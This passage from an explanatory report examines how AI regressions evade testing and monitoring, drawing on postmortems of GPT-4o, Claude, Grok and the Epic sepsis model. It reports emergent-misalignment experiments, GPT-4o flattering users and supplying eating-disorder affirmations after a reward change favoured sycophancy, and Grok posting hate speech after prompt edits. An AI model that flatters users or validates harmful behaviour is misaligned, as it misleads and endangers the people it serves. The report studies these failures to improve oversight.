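In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in much smaller models by training them on bad medical advice, and up to 40% of answers were misaligned. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it.

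These experiments used deliberately bad training data, and the 20% figure comes from questions chosen because they brought out the behaviour. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions. The experiments therefore don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning has this effect. But a company could train on poor examples by accident, for instance by using old customer service replies that nobody had checked. If it then tested the model only on customer service, it would be unlikely to notice a change elsewhere.

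### The world changes and the model does not

Distribution shift can change either factor in the probability of meeting an input x with the right answer y:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x).

For the benefits chatbot, a larger share of questions in Thai changes P(x), and a higher savings limit changes P(y | x).

When a hospital buys a new type of camera, its eye-disease model receives images that look different, even though the disease is the same. D'Amour and colleagues tested an extreme version of this change using pixelated pictures. The correct answers stayed the same, but average accuracy fell from 75.9% to 19.7%. Strong brightening reduced it only to 60.7%.

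An old test can easily miss a change in the correct answers. If a savings limit rises in April, a test set written in March will still count the old figure as correct.

The two forms can be hard to tell apart when the system does not record everything that matters. Suppose people ask the benefits chatbot whether they can claim while working part-time, without mentioning whether they are students. If 90% of non-students and 10% of students are eligible, and 10% of the people asking are students, then 82% of those asking are eligible. If the student share rises to 60%, only 42% are. The eligibility rules haven't changed, but the best short answer has gone from "probably yes" to "probably no". The agency could fix this by having the chatbot ask about student status. Retraining it on questions that leave this out would only change its guess.

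### Which changes leave a version number?

A version number is a good record of some of these changes and no record at all of others:

| Cause | Trace in the model's version number |
|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Usually a new version, because the weights are new |
| Repeating the training with another seed | New weights, but the same code, data and settings |
| Compression | A new file of weights, though the operator may keep the model's name |
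| New search component, system prompt or routing rule | None, unless the operator numbers the whole system |
| New serving engine, restart or different grouping of requests | None |
| Change in the world | None |

Search is a common example of a component outside the model. A chatbot may search for documents before it answers, and *RAGFlip* (2026) measures how replacing the search component makes results worse for some queries.

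Even routine operation can change a model's answers. Servers process requests in groups, and the size of a group can alter rounding errors enough to change the answer when two options score almost equally. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who measured how many decisions changed in two models after a change of engine, a restart or a different grouping. They attributed only the changes beyond that number to compression. The same allowance makes sense for any update, because an operator who runs each version only once may blame the new one for changes that would also have appeared between two runs of the old one.

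## How did known regressions get past the checks and reach users?

The best-documented regressions in language models are those described in postmortems, which companies publish after a failure. Three postmortems, one from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, give enough detail to reconstruct what the checks showed before users started complaining. OpenAI's covers an update that made ChatGPT flatter people, and Anthropic's cover a group of serving bugs and a series of changes to a coding tool.

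The companies wrote these accounts about themselves and chose what to disclose. They could report only failures that somebody had found, so the cases cannot show how many regressions get through testing. In the flattery and coding tool cases, journalists and users supply some outside evidence, which does not always match the company's account. Such incidents still happen. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI announced an investigation in a status page notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), without giving a cause.

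### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them.

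OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

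Each change had looked beneficial individually. An invented example shows how such changes can still do harm in combination. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the main signal has weight w and the ratings have the rest, the total rewards are

honest: 0.8w + 0.5(1 − w)

flattering: 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w).

The honest answer scores higher as long as w is above 0.6. If w starts at 0.8 and two changes each lower it by 0.15, either change alone leaves w at 0.65, and the honest answer still scores higher. Both changes together lower w to 0.5, and training starts to favour flattery.

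OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, plus some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

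OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the new or old version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. This was weak evidence that the version was good, because the test measured much the same thing that the faulty training rewarded. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, flattery raises both the training reward and the A/B score. Checking the health algorithm against actual costs had the same weakness.

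The remaining check was a trial by staff who specialise in the model's behaviour. OpenAI says some of them felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If so, testers had identified the problem and OpenAI overruled them, which is a failure of judgement more than of detection. Both accounts agree that OpenAI released the model because of the favourable numbers.

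Users complained right away, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results are good, and to announce even subtle updates.

The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. OpenAI went back from HH to GG, a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. In March, company leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Going back further would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI did not release GPT-5, a less flattering default model, until August. An A/B test compares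 a new version with the current one, so even a perfect measure of flattery would have shown only how much more HH flattered users than GG did.

### Three serving bugs at once

*A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs behind Anthropic's regression of August and September 2025. The regression involved no new model; the bugs were in the software and hardware that run its Claude models, and each had different symptoms.

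The longest-lasting regression came from a routing error. From 5 August, some short requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs, which gave worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The share was far lower for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's.

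The routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the previous one. Suppose there are 1,000 conversations of 50 requests each, and 0.8% of the requests (400) go to the wrong server. If these were scattered at random, about a third of the conversations would include a bad reply, usually just one. With perfectly sticky routing, eight conversations would consist entirely of bad replies and the other 992 would have none. The share of bad replies is the same, but the people in those eight conversations get much worse service while everyone else reports that Claude works normally. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted.

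On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, began to make some tokens probable when they should have been very unlikely. A few people who wrote in English got a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of a reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The error affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and an earlier workaround had masked it. Before a language model draws its next token at random, the server discards all but the most probable candidates. Anthropic's models calculated the probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32-bit numbers to run faster. As a result, two parts of the calculation could produce different results for which token was most probable, and the server sometimes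 discarded that token. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added the workaround.

In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic deployed new code that dealt with the mismatch, and removed the workaround as no longer necessary. But the workaround had also hidden a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. For certain models and batch sizes, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on which operations ran before the shortcut or whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

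Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and canary releases. It gives several reasons why these did not reveal the damage:

- Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token early in a reply may not change the final answer that a benchmark scores.
- The evaluations were noisy, which makes a small decline hard to separate from chance.
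- Anthropic did not run quality evaluations continuously on the live systems, where the routing error occurred.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not reported, so they had trouble reproducing the faults.

Users had noticed the problem in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only in late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change. *Model output quality* (2025), a status page, gave the first public explanation on 9 September, five weeks after the routing error began. There, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate the bugs and listed two issues as resolved. Three days later, it added that one of the two issues had also affected another model, Opus 3.

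Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the other two changes and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation. The routing repair began on 4 September and reached all of Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September. Anthropic also promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on live systems, and better tools for investigating feedback without exposing private conversations.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

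Six months later, Claude Code got worse again, this time because of changes to the tool around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three such changes and states that the API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude, was unaffected. It does not report the share of traffic affected by each change.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the tool seemed frozen. Internal tests had found slightly lower quality at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic decided that the decline in quality was worth accepting. The decline may have been larger on the hardest tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the tool and later made the setting easier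 to find, but most users kept the default. After more complaints, it reversed the change on 7 April.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it in later steps. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, because reprocessing it would be slow and expensive. A caching bug made the code keep deleting reasoning at every turn after that. If a user took a long break after turn 10, the model should have had about 20 blocks of reasoning to draw on by turn 30, but it had only the latest one. The model still had a record of its actions but had lost most of the reasons for them, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also forced the servers to reprocess text they would otherwise have stored, which probably used up people's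 usage allowances faster.

This code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the fault. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. An internal experiment made it harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed it on 10 April. Anthropic later had Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7 review the original code change with the surrounding code, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

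The last change, made on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and, unless a task needed more detail, no more than 100 in the final reply. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations while removing prompt lines one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. A single drop among several evaluations could partly be chance, although its appearance in both models makes that less likely. The instruction was not in use until April, so it cannot explain complaints that began in March.

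Those complaints had led to a public dispute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on an analysis that appeared to come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD. It found that Claude Code had begun to read less of the surrounding code before editing files and needed more correction. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reported that the analysis covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool uses. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that some of the data had probably been misread, because Anthropic had hidden the model's full reasoning from view but had not reduced it.

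Both may have been partly right. The symptoms fit the causes Anthropic later acknowledged, but Laurenzo dated the shift from late February into early March, and the first of those causes began on 4 March. Anthropic had reversed the effort change and fixed the caching bug by the time Nolan's article appeared on 14 April, but it did not publish its full account until 23 April.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users suspected that the company was saving computing power. Anthropic denies degrading its models on purpose, and outsiders cannot easily check whether this is true.

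Outside measurements do not establish the size of the decline either. The head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks. The security company Veracode found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks with the new Opus 4.7, compared with 51% and 50% for two older Claude models. Veracode was comparing models and found almost no change, so its figures are poor evidence of a decline in the tool.

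Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, run broad evaluations on every system prompt change, and release risky changes gradually. People who let Claude Code work unattended may need these safeguards most. A Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that someone working interactively can notice a bad step and correct it, but in an automated process the damage may appear only several tasks later.

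### Grok's changed instructions

Grok, a chatbot from xAI, answers users in public posts on the social network X. In 2025, changes to its instructions twice made it post offensive material.

On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when asked about baseball or a picture of a dog. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, with first documenting the behaviour that day. It lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The next evening, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m., directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The instruction was therefore deliberate, though its author presumably did not intend it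 to affect answers to unrelated questions.

xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but the person who changed the prompt circumvented it, according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI restored the old prompt, promised stricter reviews and a round-the-clock monitoring team, and began publishing its prompts.

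Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update that had introduced "deprecated code", meaning code it no longer intended to use. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and the behaviour lasted 16 hours, Maginative reports. xAI found the lines responsible by removing and varying instructions, and Willison (2025) reproduces them. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Others told it to reply like a human and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. When a thread contained hate speech, Grok therefore tended to reply with more of it. A test of the model without these lines could not have revealed the problem.

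xAI says that it observed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, so the posts had continued overnight despite the promise of constant monitoring. Its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), credited X's users with helping it to identify problems quickly.

The cause is less certain than the apology suggests, because xAI had also changed the published prompt that Monday, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes users who had noticed a milder political shift and an outside expert who attributed it to this edit. xAI attributed the Hitler posts to the other instructions.

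### Are conspicuous failures found sooner?

The table lists the failures roughly in order of duration. Each duration runs from release until the company withdrew the change or began to deploy a repair, except GPT-4o's, which runs to the end of the rollback.

| Failure | Reach | Who raised the alarm | Duration | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Public replies on X | Users and a reporter | A few hours | Old prompt restored |
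| Grok, July 2025 | Public replies on X | Users and xAI staff | 16 hours | Old instructions deleted |
| Claude Code length limit | Share not published | Anthropic, during an investigation | 4 days | Prompt line removed |
| GPT-4o flattery | ChatGPT's default model | Some testers, then users | About 5 days | Rollback to March version |
| Claude's stray characters | A small share of requests | Users and Anthropic | 8 days | Setting reversed |
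| Claude compiler bug | Share not published | Users and Anthropic | 9 to 18 days, by model | Change reversed, exact method adopted |
| Claude Code caching bug | Sessions idle for over an hour | Users | 15 days | Code corrected |
| Claude routing error | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | Users | 30 days | Routing corrected |
| Claude Code effort default | Users who kept the default | Users | 34 days | Default raised again |

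The order broadly supports the idea that conspicuous failures end sooner, and a simple model of complaints suggests why. If a system gives N replies a day, a share a of them is faulty, and a reader recognises and reports a faulty reply with probability r, the fault produces N · a · r reports a day. Suppose a system gives a million replies a day and 0.8% of them, or 8,000, are faulty. If the fault is praise of Hitler and one reader in ten reports it, there are 800 reports a day. If the fault is slightly worse code and one reader in 1,000 reports it, there are eight, which would go unnoticed among 500 routine complaints. Grok's posts were also public, so thousands of people could see and share the same reply, whereas usually only one person sees a private chat.

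However, a regression's duration depends on more than how long it takes to discover. Users complained about the lower effort setting soon after 4 March, but it lasted 34 days, mainly because Anthropic regarded it as a reasonable trade-off. The length limit was hard to notice but ended after four days because engineers were already looking for faults. A company also has more reason to hurry when its chatbot praises Hitler, and deleting a line from a prompt takes less work than correcting routing on thousands of machines.

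Even a noticeable habit can persist if it seems harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins in their metaphors. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that the word had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, but the increase did not seem alarming. It found the cause only after GPT-5.4, around March 2026. A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit had spread to answers without that personality. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as frequent in them as in other answers. By then, the next model had already started training, and it picked up the same habit.

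Quieter changes in Grok have been less well explained than its offensive posts. The Decoder reports that xAI admitted to an earlier prompt change that stopped Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of misinformation. Grok's answers on the subject stayed softer after xAI removed the instruction, and the company has not explained why.

Complaints can also be too vague to lead to a cause. In autumn 2025, users reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had got worse, although staff saw no decline in their own use or in the main product metrics. A dedicated team spent a week testing hypotheses. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and long sessions lost accuracy each time the tool summarised them to save space. A bug that made answers switch language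 mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

The team's report did not mention another fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the outside developer johnzfitch describes tracing it to a security measure in a version released on 1 October. The measure removed settings that some users' programs needed to find fast mathematical libraries. Those programs then used slower libraries without showing an error message, and one benchmark took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. OpenAI merged a fix on 9 January 2026, 100 days after the release. This is the developer's own account, though OpenAI's release notes credit the investigation. The fault cannot explain the complaints from September, because it did not exist then, and it affected only people with particular set-ups. If none of them had been willing to trace it, it might have lasted much longer, and it would not have appeared in any list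 of known regressions.

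## Why do routine monitoring signals miss harmful behaviour?

OpenAI and Anthropic were both monitoring their systems when these regressions reached users. Operators typically watch error logs, average scores, user ratings and complaints, but a harmful output often changes none of these. Some operators also compare a system's outputs with what happened later. This comparison can mislead them, because a system's measured accuracy sometimes rises as it does more harm.

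### Logs, scores, ratings and complaints

Uptime and error logs record whether the system received a request, how long it took to answer and whether anything crashed, so they reveal an outage within seconds. In their NIST report, Rao and colleagues call this operational monitoring and distinguish it from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. Operational monitoring would not catch the benefits chatbot's wrong savings limit.

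Average scores come closer to measuring behaviour. When an operator runs a fixed test on the live system every day, a faulty update may lower the score, but only if the test includes the kind of case that got worse. Scoring a sample of real replies avoids that limit but costs more, and a rare, severe failure still barely changes the average.

User ratings come from the few people who bother to respond. One participant in a NIST workshop expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or to answer only when unhappy. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day and 5% of them annoy the user. If 10% of annoyed users leave a rating and 1% of the others do, the operator receives 500 bad ratings and 950 good ones, so 34% of ratings are bad. The operator could still use this distorted figure by watching how it changes. But if an update doubles the number of wrong answers about savings limits, the ratings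 may not change, because people who believe a wrong answer rate it like a right one. Ratings can even improve as behaviour gets worse, as they did when ChatGPT flattered its users. People also sometimes approve of conversations that harm them.

Complaints uncovered most of the regressions in the last section, but they depend on someone noticing the harm and knowing where to report it. Someone refused a loan, for example, cannot recognise bias from that single decision. Rao and colleagues cite research on harm spread across thousands of people, which may be unobservable in any single case. Workshop participants also thought that current monitoring of AI incidents depends too much on news coverage.

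### Outcomes that arrive late

The obvious way to check a system's predictions is to compare them with what later happens, but this can take a long time. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 one-year loans a month, and its model gets worse in January. The lender won't know whether all of January's loans were repaid until the following January, after it has made about 12,000 loans with the faulty model.

Labels that have already arrived can mislead, because bad outcomes are often recorded before good ones. If 100 of the 1,000 January loans will default at an even pace over the year, 25 will have defaulted after three months, and no borrower will have finished repaying. Counting only completed cases gives a default rate of 100%. Counting every other loan as good gives 2.5%, a quarter of the final 10%. The lender should instead compare default rates at the same loan age, such as three months, under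 the new and old models.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* proposes a similar shortcut for hospitals. If a model predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, the hospital can monitor how well it predicts survival for five days. This gives an earlier warning of some failures, but it could miss that a model has become worse at recognising patients who die in the third week.

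### Refused applicants have no repayment record

Some labels never arrive because the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. For example, a lender finds out whether an approved applicant repays, but not whether a refused applicant would have. Statisticians call these selective labels.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. A lender replaces its model with a stricter one:

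| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and repaid | 630 | 475 |
| Approved, but defaulted | 70 | 25 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 170 | 325 |
| Refused, and would have defaulted | 130 | 175 |
| Accuracy on approved loans | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy on all applicants | 76% | 65% |

The lender can fill in only the first two rows, so it sees accuracy rise from 90% to 95%. But the number of wrongful refusals almost doubles, and accuracy on all applicants falls by 11 percentage points. If the 155 additional people it wrongly refuses all belong to one subgroup, the lender can't see that from the repayment records either.

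The lender can see that it now approves 50% of applicants instead of 70%. This drop should prompt questions, but it would also be the right response to a riskier group of applicants. To check whether the model is wrongly refusing people, the lender could approve a random 5% of those it would refuse. Under the new model that means 25 loans, of which about 16 would be repaid, suggesting that roughly 65% of refusals are wrong. With so few loans the margin of error is about 19 points, and reducing it to five would take 400 loans. The lender would also lose money on the roughly one-third of these borrowers who default.

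### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In the lending example the decision hides an outcome, but a decision can also change one. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will deteriorate unless treated. A model flags 100 patients, including 50 of those who would deteriorate, so half of its warnings are right and it catches half of the cases. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent 40 of the 50 from deteriorating.

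The hospital's records now show 10 deteriorations among the flagged patients and 50 among the rest. Judged by these records, only 10% of warnings were right and the model caught only 17% of cases (10 of 60). If the doctors had prevented every deterioration among the flagged patients, every warning would look wrong.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When a model's warnings raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured detection rate was about 40% too low and its measured share of correct warnings was about 65% too low, even though the model had not changed. A hospital that relied on these figures might retrain or withdraw a model that was saving lives.

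They propose a correction. Let P(D|A) be the observed rate of deterioration among flagged patients, P(A) the share of patients flagged, and C the change that the model has caused in the overall rate of deterioration. The share of warnings that would have been right without treatment is

P(D|A) − C / P(A).

In the example, the model cut the overall rate from 10% to 6%, so C is −0.04 and the formula gives 0.10 + 0.04/0.10 = 0.50, the correct figure. C is hard to find because it requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works. That estimate will be wrong if doctors choose whom to treat for reasons that aren't in the records, and no test can rule this out. The method also assumes that each patient gets one prediction and that the model influences doctors only through its warnings.

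### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

The opposite error is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients predicted to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who would have benefited.

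Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's measured performance. Take 100 patients with each type of tumour, and assume that radiotherapy does not prolong survival in the slow-growing type:

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing: alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

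Twenty more people die within six months, but the AUC rises because the model now separates survivors from non-survivors more clearly. Someone monitoring only the AUC would therefore consider the release a success.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after release, and harmful if some group's outcomes get worse. They then prove when each happens in a simple setting, where one yes-or-no characteristic drives the prediction and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If a treatment never makes anyone worse off and doctors reserve it for patients with a good prognosis, the model is always self-fulfilling. High accuracy on past data offers no protection, since it does not enter into the proof. The meaning of a change in AUC depends on what doctors did before:

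| Who gets treatment under the model | Treatment before the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The cancer centre is in the first row. Its patients with slow-growing tumours get the same treatment as before, so the AUC can rise only if the other patients do worse. The hospital that acted on the warnings is in the last row, where a falling AUC is a good sign.

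Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, can reveal problems that AUC misses. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. A calibration check would reveal this discrepancy but not its cause. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after release has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or they changed treatment only where it has no effect. Researchers assess calibration much less often than AUC.

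Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so the table is a guide to what can go wrong, not a test. But van Amsterdam and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ordinary treatment effects, including harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses a starker case, in which doctors predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma, withdraw life support for that reason, and the patient dies. The death matches the prediction whether or not the patient could have recovered.

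The most reliable check is a trial that measures patients' health instead of the model's accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which doctors or other caregivers get access to the model, then comparing the average outcomes of the two groups' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after release is easier, but other changes in care can distort the result. Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding a tool becomes ethically harder once it is part of standard care, which is a reason to run the trial early.

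### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At a score threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

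Much of the gap came from the labels. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by the university's health policy institute (IHPI), Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, and its failure to flag cases they missed could not count as an error.

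Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases, and the choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUC, which covers every threshold. Finding those 183 patients would be a real benefit, but staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged stays for each one.

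A model's AUC can fall when staff act on its warnings, and van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest re-examining this study for that reason. That explanation seems unlikely here, because Epic described the set-up as hypothetical, which suggests that staff were not acting on the alerts.

A later study at the same hospital found that the model's score depended heavily on which predictions the researchers counted. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospital stays:

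| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids or relevant tests before the patient met the criteria. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so its risk score could rise because a doctor had already prescribed them. Early predictions also used less data, which may explain part of the fall in AUC. A hospital that included every prediction in its evaluation would have measured an excellent AUC, even though the model gave doctors little new information.

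Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The company switched to an international definition of sepsis based on organ failure and suspected infection. Hospitals can now tune the model on their own past patients.

The new version performs better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. For predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13%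 and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Even this study has selective labels, because it counts an infection as suspected only if a clinician ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody suspected would count as healthy, and the model would be scored as correct for not raising an alert. The alerts may also have led doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, which would create labels that matched the model's predictions. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

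They did not measure whether the new model saves lives. A model can be accurate without helping patients, or help them despite being inaccurate. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that a study at MetroHealth in Cleveland found that patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes with Epic's warning system.

### Privacy, divided information and weak incentives

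Finding these failures often requires combining a system's inputs and outputs with information about what happened to people afterwards. Rao and colleagues describe why organisations struggle to do this. They drew on 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025, which NIST says had more than 250 participants. Two reviewers sorted participants' statements into themes.

This is good evidence of what practitioners regard as obstacles, but it cannot show how common each obstacle is or how much harm it causes. Two of the workshops were by invitation only. NIST made no recordings and worked from near-verbatim notes. It found the papers through its own experts, participants' suggestions, searches and citations. Participants were anonymous, so readers cannot check their accounts.

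Privacy is one obstacle. Conversation logs may contain personal data that an operator cannot legally share without consent, and some companies promise business customers not to share their data. Removing names is not always enough, because the times and details of someone's activity can still identify them. Operators can study summaries of many conversations instead, but these lose detail and may omit a rare harmful exchange.

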